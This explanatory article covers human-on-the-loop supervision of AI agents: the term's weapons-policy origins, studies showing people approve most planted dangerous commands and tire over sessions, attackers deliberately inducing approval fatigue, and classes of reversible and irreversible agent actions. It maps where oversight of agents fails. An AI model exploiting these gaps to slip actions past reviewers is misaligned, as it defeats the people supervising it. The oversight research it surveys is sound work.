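# Human-on-the-loop supervision of AI agents: when intervening afterwards is enough and when it is not

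## What is human-on-the-loop supervision?

In human-on-the-loop supervision, an automated system acts without waiting for permission while a person watches or reviews its work and can stop or correct it. The phrase comes from weapons policy, and the idea comes from control engineering. Developers now apply this kind of supervision to AI agents, software that can run commands, edit files and send payments on its own. It falls between having a person approve every action and letting the system run with nobody in a position to step in.

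An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by using tools. Most agents are built around a large language model, which produces only text. To delete a file, for example, the model writes a request in a fixed format, naming a tool and its inputs, and ordinary software carries it out. This request is known as a tool call. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how developers build these systems, calls the software around the model the "harness". It describes a cycle in which the harness gives the model a view of the current state, the model picks an action, the harness executes it and returns the result, and the model revises its plan. That cycle is the loop, and supervision arrangements differ in where a person stands in relation to it.

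Nearly all supervision happens at the tool call, because that is where the model's text can first change something outside the model. The call also passes through software other than the model, so a harness can check permissions, hold the request, log it, or save the old state in case someone wants to restore it.

### One job, three arrangements

Suppose a company uses an agent to tidy a shared drive of 4,000 files. The agent has to rename files to a common pattern, archive finished projects and delete duplicates, and the office manager is responsible for the result. Partway through, the agent finds two copies of a contract that are identical except that one has signatures on the last page. The agent misclassifies the signed copy as a duplicate and issues a call to delete it.

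In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, the agent waits for a person's approval before an action takes effect. The harness holds the call at an approval gate, a point where an action waits until a person or a program allows it, and the manager sees a request to delete a file. If the manager opens both copies, the contract is kept. But after clicking "yes" two hundred times that afternoon, the manager may approve the deletion without checking, because attention tends to fall as requests pile up. This decline is known as approval fatigue.

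Under human-on-the-loop supervision, an agent acts without waiting for approval. If it is deleting files, for example, its manager may watch a live list of tool calls or read a summary on Friday, but either way each file is gone before anyone can object. The manager can then only halt the run, restore files from the drive's trash folder, or both.

Under full automation, also called human-out-of-the-loop, the agent acts with nobody in a position to intervene during the run. A lawyer discovers the loss when looking for the signed copy. The lawyer may still recover it from a backup, but nobody planned that check, and it could as easily happen in two years as in two days. A fully automated agent can still have limits. Zhou and colleagues list maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts among the controls that production harnesses enforce. A cap of fifty deletions per run would limit the damage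 here even with nobody watching.

The agent is the same in each version of the story. Zhou and colleagues call the level of autonomy "a configurable parameter of the harness", which operators can set per task and per tool. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose permission modes run from fully autonomous execution to mandatory approval of every tool call. The office manager could let the agent rename and move files freely but require approval for every deletion. Asking whether an agent is "on the loop" is therefore a little misleading, because the answer can differ from one kind of tool call to the next within a single run.

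### Watching live and reviewing afterwards

Human-on-the-loop supervision can mean either watching an agent live, with the power to stop it, or reviewing its finished work, with the power to repair it. A company can have one without the other, and the two fail in different ways.

Stopping the agent protects only the files it has not yet reached. If it deletes forty files a minute and the manager takes three minutes to notice a problem, 120 files are gone by the time the manager hits the stop button, and stopping does not restore them. Live watching also requires someone to be at the screen at the right moment, which is hard for an office manager with other work to do.

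Reviewing a run afterwards cannot prevent anything that happened in it, so its value depends entirely on repair. But the reviewer can choose when to do the review, and can see patterns that a single call does not reveal. For example, one deleted PDF looks like housekeeping, but thirty deleted PDFs, all signed copies, suggest a fault in how the model recognizes duplicates.

Both are forms of after-the-fact intervention, which means stopping or reversing an action, or repairing its harm, after it has taken effect. Both have to happen within the intervention window, the time between an action and the moment its harm can no longer be undone. If the drive empties its trash after thirty days and no other backup exists, a weekly review leaves plenty of time, but a quarterly review will usually come too late. Whether a review comes in time depends on the action as well as on the reviewer. If the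 agent had emailed the contract to the wrong client, there might have been hardly any window at all.

### What has to go right

For a person on the loop to undo a mistake, five things have to hold, one after another:

1. The system records the action.
2. Someone notices it.
3. That person judges it correctly.
4. That person has the authority and the means to stop the agent.
5. Someone can repair the effect.

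The record comes first because a supervisor rarely sees the action itself, only a trace of it. An audit log records who did what and when, so that a supervisor can reconstruct events. Zhou and colleagues describe a harness as typically logging every model invocation, tool call, and read or write to the agent's memory, along with traces that tie each action to the steps that led to it. A log line such as "deleted contract_v2.pdf" is enough to notice a deletion but not to judge it, because it leaves out what was in the file and which other file the model had treated it as a duplicate of.

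The manager may notice the line but not recognize a problem, since the agent was there to delete duplicates. A manager who does spot the problem may be entitled to halt the run but have no account on the server where it runs, or may have a working stop button but no clear right to use it on another department's project. Both the authority and the means to stop the agent still matter after a run ends, because an agent on a nightly schedule will make the same mistake the next night. Repairing the damage may fall to someone else, such as whoever administers the backups.

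The more links the chain has, the more likely it is to fail. If each of the five links held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and roughly four in ten mistakes would go uncorrected. These figures are only illustrative, because real links are not independent. A missing record makes both noticing and judging a mistake much harder, while a long intervention window gives a slow supervisor more chances to notice it.

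On-the-loop supervision lets the agent act without waiting for approval, but much more has to go right than with an approval gate. A gate shows the proposed action to a person, who can stop it by refusing, and a refused action leaves nothing to repair. The person must still judge the action correctly, which is the only human step that the gate does not make more reliable.

### Where the term comes from

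The idea predates the term "human-on-the-loop". From the 1960s on, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied what engineers came to call supervisory control. In this arrangement, a person sets goals for a computer that runs the machinery from moment to moment, then monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong.

Terms such as "human-on-the-loop" became prominent through the debate over autonomous weapons. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, sorted robotic weapons into three kinds. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do so "under the oversight of a human operator who can override the robots' actions". Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human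 input. The terms predate the report, which presents the division as already in use and quotes an earlier US Air Force prediction that humans would move from being "in the loop" to "on the loop", monitoring how machines execute certain decisions.

The report's category of "fully autonomous weapon" includes weapons that have a human on the loop when the supervision is so limited that they are in effect out-of-the-loop weapons. The report said that no fully autonomous weapon existed yet, but commentators already doubted how much human supervision achieved in simpler defense systems, which the report classed as automatic. One of these is the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch quotes Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, as saying that the C-RAM's operator has only a veto, has half a second to use it, and will seldom dare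 to overrule the machine. This is a commentator's judgement and not a measurement of what operators did, but half a second leaves little time to intervene even for an operator willing to do so. Germany designed another automatic system, the NBS Mantis, to protect its military bases. Its operator "only has to monitor" automatic detection and firing, and Human Rights Watch found the sources unclear on whether monitoring included any ability to override, without which the operator could only watch.

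Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The department later reissued it as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), with the same number and much of the same substance. Its glossary does not use the word "loop". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected, a class that Human Rights Watch (2013) compared with its own in-the-loop weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

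Supervised weapons are a subset of autonomous weapons in this scheme, whereas *Losing Humanity* put them in a separate category. The 2012 directive called them "human-supervised", and the 2023 text calls them "operator-supervised". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the new text also dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon. That edit seems to make little difference, since the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

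The Department of Defense's definition of the supervised class requires a design that lets operators intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An operator with a stop button does not satisfy this definition if the button takes effect too late. The definition does not mention repair, because nobody can recall a shell that has hit something. On-the-loop supervision of weapons therefore means watching them live with the power to stop them. It has no real equivalent to reviewing finished work and correcting it.

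The 2012 version of the Department of Defense directive allowed human-supervised weapons for local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, which come too fast or in too great a number for anyone to approve each shot. It barred these weapons from selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version keeps a similar allowance, for "materiel targets", and exempts these uses from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons must pass before development and again before fielding.

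In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue a new version of that directive, which put the deadline in early September. He also required a review every year, the directive's first fixed revision cycle according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. International talks have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons either, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The definitions given here are from the January 2023 version of the directive.

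### From weapons to software agents

None of this policy governs an agent that tidies files, because the Department of Defense directive excludes cyberspace capabilities and any system that is not a weapon. Software developers borrowed the vocabulary by analogy, and it gained its second meaning, review and repair, because files have backups and code has earlier versions. This broader sense also appears in national security policy. The White House memorandum covers AI in general, and under its definition a system is controllable if people can monitor its "operation and outcomes" and correct problems when necessary. That monitoring includes both watching the system live and reviewing its results.

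Zhou and colleagues distinguish three common patterns of human oversight for software agents. In pre-execution approval, the agent pauses before every potentially consequential action and asks for confirmation. In post-execution review, the agent acts and a person then inspects the results. With escalation triggers, the agent runs on its own but halts for human input when the harness detects a risk signal, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a threshold.

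Pre-execution approval is human-in-the-loop supervision. Post-execution review can be either in the loop or on the loop, because Zhou and colleagues have the inspection come "before committing or continuing". Suppose the tidying agent works on a copy of the drive, and the manager checks the copy before it replaces the original. The agent has finished its work, but the company's real files will not change until the manager agrees. The manager is therefore in the loop with respect to the real files, giving one large approval instead of thousands of small ones. If the agent works on the live drive and the manager reads the summary on Friday, the manager is on the loop. The difference is whether the action has already taken effect when the manager reviews it, regardless of what the product calls the feature.

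Escalation combines the two arrangements. A person is on the loop for ordinary calls, if someone does watch or review them, and in the loop for calls that set off a signal. Operators can build such triggers with hooks, which are small pieces of their own code that the harness runs at set moments, such as when the agent calls a tool or writes a file. A hook that holds every deletion is easy to write, but in a job that consists largely of deleting duplicates, it would bring back most of the interruptions the manager wanted to avoid. A hook that holds only deletions of signed contracts would be far more useful, but it would have to recognize a signed contract, the same task the model got wrong.

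## Why not have a person approve every action?

Requiring a person to approve every action has fewer points of failure than supervision, but only if that person reads each action before approving it. The case for supervision is that agents now make too many tool calls for anyone to read them all, and that people who must approve them one by one soon stop trying to read them.

Agents take many actions even in ordinary work. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Those sessions include 2 million tool calls and 229,000 user messages, which is about nine calls per message and more than a hundred per session. Jobs are also getting longer. By May 2026, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, a quarter of sampled individual users had given Codex, the company's coding agent,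 at least one job that would take a person more than eight hours.

Coding agents usually ask a person to approve only some of their actions. Many run in a sandbox, a restricted area where commands can change only certain files and often cannot reach the internet, and ask when they need to leave it. This still produces many requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 stay in the sandbox. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have stopped the agent until someone answered. One developer in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that approval defeats the point of a fast tool, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

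Many developers respond by turning off approval requests. By June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. At OpenAI, too, Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of internal users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run any Python program it can write.

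Of the 290 reports of agents damaging files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt that displayed a command without making its effect on the files clear. These reports can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files, because few people report runs that went well. But they suggest that a strict approval requirement can leave people less protected than a looser one if they switch the strict one off and would have kept the looser one on.

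### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that tested whether people read the permission prompts they leave switched on. Anthropic had hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior mattered. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

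Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic also tried the same commands on Claude Code's auto mode, in which an automatic check decides on tool calls instead of the user. The check blocked 937 of them (89%). Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, pointed out that the other 11% would have run.

The check blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, and people blocked six that the check allowed. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110. People caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the check allowed. If they behaved the same way with the check in place, having a person review the commands it allowed would have raised the catch rate by about half a percentage point.

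Testers also blocked a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. The natural explanation is approval fatigue, which worries other companies besides Anthropic. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, identifies it as a core vulnerability, and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to cause it deliberately.

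But fatigue cannot explain most of the misses, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even early in their sessions. Some may never have read the commands, and others may have read them without understanding them. The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is also weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the figures compare different people at different points rather than following the same people as they tire. If the more careful testers tended to have shorter sessions, part of the fall would come from their absence later on.

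Developers describe their own reviewing more favorably. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

It is unclear how far the 13.6% carries over to real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so a wrong approval did them no harm, and a developer whose own database is at stake might look more carefully. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which ought to have made them more careful than usual, and it is hard to say which effect is larger. Anthropic also chose obviously dangerous commands, which are probably easier for an automatic check to catch. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the check missed 17% of a small set of real cases. Anthropic also sells the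 product that the result favors, and it published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default.

The same announcement includes some evidence from real sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because users chose their own mode and a model did the grading. The comparison could also mislead if the safety systems flagged the two kinds of session at different rates.

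A larger gap in the case for supervision is that Anthropic compared approval by a person with approval by a program. It did not test whether a person who watched the run, or read about it afterwards, would have caught the command. That person may not do well either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to work with a web-browsing agent and check its results. On one task, comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium, ten of twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In a later study, also with 12 people, a redesigned display helped them find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

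### What gets people to look

People catch far more in some other experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading recent bank transactions or announcing publicly that the user was traveling. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached.

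Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tried changing the question that reviewers are asked. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which would have broken a restriction the user had set. In their main example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor report.csv, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent built it from raw invoice rows.

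Volunteers shown a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of the forbidden requests. The rate fell to 24.2% when the prompt quoted the user's restriction and stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the new one. A plain log of the same facts in time order lowered the rate to 32.5%, so most of the improvement came from having the facts at all. With 20 people per group, the further improvement from assembling the facts into a statement could be due to chance.

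Better questions take longer to answer. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33.2 seconds with the fullest one. Volunteers also found the work more demanding and turned down slightly more legitimate requests. At 33 seconds each, a person would need more than six and a half hours to answer the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot, and about 92 hours to approve all 10,000 actions.

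Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, even though the testers faced more obvious dangers. One likely reason is that bad requests were common in Yan's study. When between a third and a half of requests deserve a refusal, people soon learn that checking is worthwhile. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command in a session that could include dozens of harmless ones, which is closer to real work. Yan's participants also read plain descriptions of each action, and their sessions lasted about 11 minutes. Someone reading shell commands at the end of a working day would probably block far fewer than 59.6% of the bad ones.

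The kind of question also seems to matter. Anthropic reports that in everyday use of Claude Code, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, which describe what the agent intends to do before it starts work. One reason may be that people pay attention when questions are rare and concern something they care about. Most products instead show a raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative ways to ask. Developers do say they look harder when more is at stake, with 76.6% telling Salerno and colleagues that they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully.

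The contrast between 97% and 39% proves less than it seems to. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests in its snapshot, or 99%, and fatigue can't explain that rate because the reviewer is a program. Users also often reject a plan only because they want the work done differently. The 39% suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch.

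Asking less often may not help either. In a second group of Yan's participants, a model let eight of the 18 actions through automatically and left ten for the person, including all seven excess ones. This group blocked 53.9% of the excess actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 questions. A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for things like spending money or deleting files. They faced about 11 questions each and blocked only about 40% of the excess actions. They had mostly chosen "ask", and a person had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that ran in this group. Yan compared whole designs and did not isolate the effect of the number of questions, and ten minutes is too short for much fatigue to build up.

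### What experienced users do instead

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the main evidence on how people's supervision of agents changes with practice. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.

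Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring the work and intervening when something needs correcting, instead of approving each action. A less reassuring explanation is complacency, where people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong for a few hundred sessions.

The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence for active monitoring than it seems, because some of it would happen anyway. A user who approves each call can object by clicking "no", but once approval is automatic, the user can object during the run only by interrupting it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steered newcomers towards approving each action. The experienced users were also unusual. Anthropic counted only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February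 had averaged about five a day.

People seem to interrupt agents more often to correct their work than to prevent damage. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic does not list preventing damage among the common reasons. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval*. While 65% said they intervened when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. People can watch an agent closely for the quality of its work and still overlook a command that deletes a database.

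Wu and colleagues' survey found evidence for both explanations. In support of the monitoring explanation, 57% of the developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. But 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, and the figure was almost as high, at 61%, among those who reviewed code carefully. Developers who gave agents more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review when the agent did ask, and they were no more likely to use other safeguards. Only 20% logged or audited what their agents did. These are self-reports, and they don't show whether autonomy makes people careless or careless people grant more autonomy. They are still evidence against the idea that people who approve fewer actions compensate in other ways.

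Settling the question requires a count of the harmful actions that nobody stopped, and neither Anthropic's usage data nor the surveys include one. Without it, an interruption rate of 9% is consistent with users catching nearly all harmful actions or almost none.

Newer figures suggest that users watch agents live less often than they review the work afterwards. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected up to September 2026, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns but pushed back against its output in 45.7%, often with a correction or a report that something had failed. These users were early adopters who agreed to publish their logs, so their habits may not be typical. Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise, so February's figures for newcomers reflect defaults that many newcomers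 no longer see.

If half of supervision consists of objecting to finished work, a lot depends on how much of that work can be undone. Anthropic's February study examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its programming interface, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each call separately, so the figure could miss the combined effect of several harmless-looking calls. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo, and the irreversible share may well be higher in finance or medicine. Claude also judged that 73% of calls had a person in the loop in some way, which Anthropic treats as an upper bound because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none.

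Despite those doubts, a rate of 0.8% would leave a person only 80 questions to answer in a batch of 10,000 actions, which would take about 45 minutes at 33 seconds each. Anthropic cites its usage study to argue that regulators should not require people to approve every action, a rule that would be inconvenient for a company selling agents. But in the August announcement that made auto mode the default, Anthropic still recommended that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business and its customers depend on.

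## When can an agent's mistake be undone?

A person can fully undo an agent's mistake only if a record of the previous state exists, the person has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has yet seen or acted on the change. Otherwise, someone may still be able to remedy the mistake at a price, such as a cancellation fee, but some mistakes are permanent. Whether a mistake can be undone often depends on the circumstances as well as the command. For example, a deleted file can be restored while a backup exists, but the deletion may be permanent a month later if the backup is gone.

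People using early language-model agents usually checked the model's code or proposed action before running it. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argued that judging the result is often easier. They accepted that for some work, such as an audit report, it may be better to check the process.

Running an action before anyone has checked it is risky, so GoEx, software that executes models' actions, combined undo with "damage confinement", which limits what an agent can reach when undo is unavailable. For example, a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to a bank account. GoEx confined damage crudely, by searching the user's request for the name of a service and releasing only that service's credentials. A request to send a message on Slack, a workplace chat service, would unlock Slack but not the bank, and the agent could still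 send the wrong Slack message.

GoEx offered two ways to undo a change to a database, reversal and versioning. In reversal, the model writes a second command that cancels the first, such as deleting a row that the first command added. Other people can keep using the database in the meantime, but the undo works only if the model wrote it correctly, so GoEx first tried both commands on a small mock database. Versioning keeps the earlier state. For databases, GoEx held the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user committed it or rolled it back. For files, it used Git, which records successive versions.

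Holding a transaction open guarantees a clean undo but slows the work somewhat. It also puts the user in the loop, as when a manager checks a copy of a drive before it replaces the original.

Patil and colleagues also observed that what can be undone depends on access. Someone with full control of a file system can restore almost anything in it, while an ordinary Gmail user can undo much less. Software can partly make up for limited access by saving a copy of an email before deleting it, but this doesn't help with sent emails, which "cannot be unsent after some time has elapsed".

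### Making good what nobody can reverse

Database researchers faced a similar problem decades earlier. If any part of a database transaction fails, the database normally discards the whole transaction. To make this possible, the transaction locks the data it uses, so one that runs for hours delays others that need the same data. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed writing a long transaction as a sequence of short ones, called a saga. Each short transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes. If the sequence can't be completed, the system runs "compensating transactions" to amend the part that has already happened.

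Each step T therefore needs a partner C that compensates for it. If a saga fails after step j, the full history is:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Developers often explain this with the example of a trip, which *Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* also uses. Suppose an agent books a flight, then a hotel room, then an airport transfer timed to meet the flight. It then tries to buy a conference ticket, but the conference has sold out. The system cancels the transfer, then the hotel, then the flight. The reverse order matters because later steps can rely on earlier ones. If the system cancelled the flight first and then broke down, the transfer would still be booked to meet a flight the passenger was no longer taking.

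Compensation leads to a state that people can accept, which may differ from the state before the mistake. In the traveler's case, the airline may keep a $60 fee, and the hotel may have turned away another guest while the agent was holding the room.

The saga pattern suits agents because they often work across several companies' systems. The Main Thread's *The Saga Pattern* describes how web service developers rediscovered sagas almost three decades after the original paper, when they found that no single rollback covers several separate databases. An agent that books through an airline, a hotel and a taxi firm likewise can't undo all three bookings with a single rollback.

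But a saga starts compensating when a step fails, and many of an agent's mistakes cause no failure that software can detect. If the agent books the whole trip for the wrong week, every step succeeds, and a person has to notice the mistake before free cancellation ends. Someone must also have worked out in advance how to compensate for each step, and a cancellation can itself fail.

### Four classes of action

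A supervisor who steps in partway through a run needs to know which completed steps can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes by their effect on W, the state of the world outside the agent. In the paper's notation, exec(a) is the effect of running action a, and id is the effect of doing nothing. The symbol ∘ joins two effects, with the right-hand one happening first, and ≡ means "has the same effect as".

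- Idempotent (I): the action does not change W, and exec(a) ∘ exec(a) ≡ exec(a). Reading a file is an example.
- Reversible (R): an inverse action a⁻¹ exists such that exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id. An agent can create a file, for instance, and then delete it.
- Compensable (K): no exact inverse exists, but a compensating action comp(a) leaves W in a state that is acceptable under the new instructions. Booking a ticket is compensable if the airline will cancel it for a fee.
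- Irreversible (X): no compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive. Deleting the only copy of some data falls here.

The formula for the idempotent class is too weak on its own, because it requires only that running an action twice has the same effect as running it once. Deleting a file also meets that requirement. The condition that the action does not change W excludes such actions.

Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive the cost of changing course. If the new instructions conflict with an idempotent action, there is nothing to undo. Undoing a reversible action has the same cost as running its inverse, and undoing a compensable one always has some cost. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new instructions, the agent cannot fully satisfy them. These results follow almost directly from the definitions, but they mean that a smarter model can't lower the cost once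 the action has run, though it may make fewer mistakes to begin with. Changing the tools does help, for example by adding a cancel function, as does arranging the work so that irreversible steps come last.

Zhai and colleagues summarize a task T by its reversibility ratio, the share of the available tools that are idempotent or reversible. If A_T is the set of tools the agent has for the task, then:

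ρ(T) = |{a ∈ A_T : class(a) ∈ {I, R}}| / |A_T|

An agent that can read files, create files, search the web and send email has a ratio ρ of 3/4, because the paper classes email as compensable. The paper infers that in a run of n actions, at least (1 − ρ)n on average will carry an unavoidable cost, or 25 emails in a run of 100. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With these four tools, an agent that reads 99 files and sends one email has the same ratio as one that sends 100 emails. The ratio is therefore a rough guide to what an agent could do, but it is little help in predicting which actions the agent will take.

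They also tested a method for handling new instructions. It finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them, undoes everything from that point on and makes a new plan. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, this matched the quality of starting over while discarding about one-fifteenth as many completed steps. However, the published algorithm runs its undo steps in their original order instead of in reverse, which could strand the driver at the airport. The tools in these runs were also simulated and already labelled with their class. With real tools, someone has to classify them first.

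### What exact restoration requires

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) proposed a scheme for classifying tools that agents already use by how reversible their effects are. The scheme, published in November, has five classes, each with a suggested policy. The examples are tools whose effects Waghmare and Sufi later tested.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
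|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Show the changes queued for the next version in Git |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that outsiders have not seen change | Act, then notify | Record a new version in Git |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Create a database table |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Clear the queue of changes in Git |
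| R4, irreversible | Nothing will recall it or make it good | Never act autonomously | Change data in a database |

Under the R1 policy, the agent acts and then notifies a person, which is human-on-the-loop supervision. From R2 upward, the agent normally has to ask before acting, so a person is in the loop.

R1 sets three requirements for exact restoration. The earlier state must be recorded in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The "principal", meaning the actor whose powers are in question, must already be able to write that state back without help. No outside party must have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

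The tidying agent's deletion of the signed contract from the company's shared drive is fully reversible if the file is in the trash folder, the office manager can open that folder, and nobody outside the company was relying on the file. The first requirement would fail if the agent had emptied the trash and no backup existed. The second would fail if only the IT department could open the trash. If the agent had instead moved the contract to a public folder, the third would fail once someone had read it, because moving the file back would not undo that. An audit log can meet the first requirement, for example by recording an old setting in full, but it does not help with the other two.

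The second requirement refers to a particular principal, so the same action can belong to different classes for different principals. A deletion may be R3 for an agent that cannot access the trash and R1 for a manager who can. In everyday terms, R1 actions are reversible, R2 compensable and R4 irreversible. R3 has no everyday equivalent, because whether an R3 action is reversible depends on who is available to reverse it and how much effort that takes.

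Waghmare and Sufi then labeled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They put 333 (62.1%) in R0 because these tools change nothing. They labeled the other 203 as follows: 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. By this count, only about 15% of these 203 tools allow exact restoration, and more than half are irreversible.

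That figure is much higher than Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible, but Anthropic's estimate counts calls, while a registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it. Waghmare and Sufi also labeled each tool by its broadest possible effect, so a tool that can run any database command is classified by the worst command it could run, unless a rule picks out a safer use.

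The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, matching the draft label on 75 (50.7%). Another 67 ratings put the tool in a higher class, meaning harder to undo, and six put it in a lower one. The check was not independent, because Sufi is a coauthor and, for 139 of the 148 tools, approved AI-proposed ratings in batches.

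Most of the disagreement was in the middle of the scale. Sufi kept 28 of the 34 R0 labels in the sample and 30 of the 34 R4 labels, but only one of the 31 R1 labels. Sufi moved fifteen of the other R1 tools to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. The sample overstates the overall disagreement because it included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives a match of roughly 74%, but the draft and the review almost never agreed on R1, the class that would let an agent act first and tell someone later.

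Waghmare and Sufi attribute the differences partly to unstated assumptions, such as whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who would carry out the recovery. A label such as "restorable" is therefore hard to use without knowing what its author assumed.

### When an undo erases someone else's work

Even when everyone agrees that the state before an action can be restored, restoring it may be the wrong thing to do. Suppose that at 9:00 a draft agreement gives customers 30 days to pay. The system saves a snapshot of the file, and the agent then mistakenly changes the term to 60 days. At 10:00 a colleague adds a delivery address three paragraphs below. At 11:00 the manager notices the agent's mistake and restores the 9:00 snapshot, which also removes the address.

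The payment term is right again, but the delivery address is gone. The file now matches its 9:00 state, so a check that compares the two would report a perfect recovery. The colleague may not find out until a delivery goes to the wrong place.

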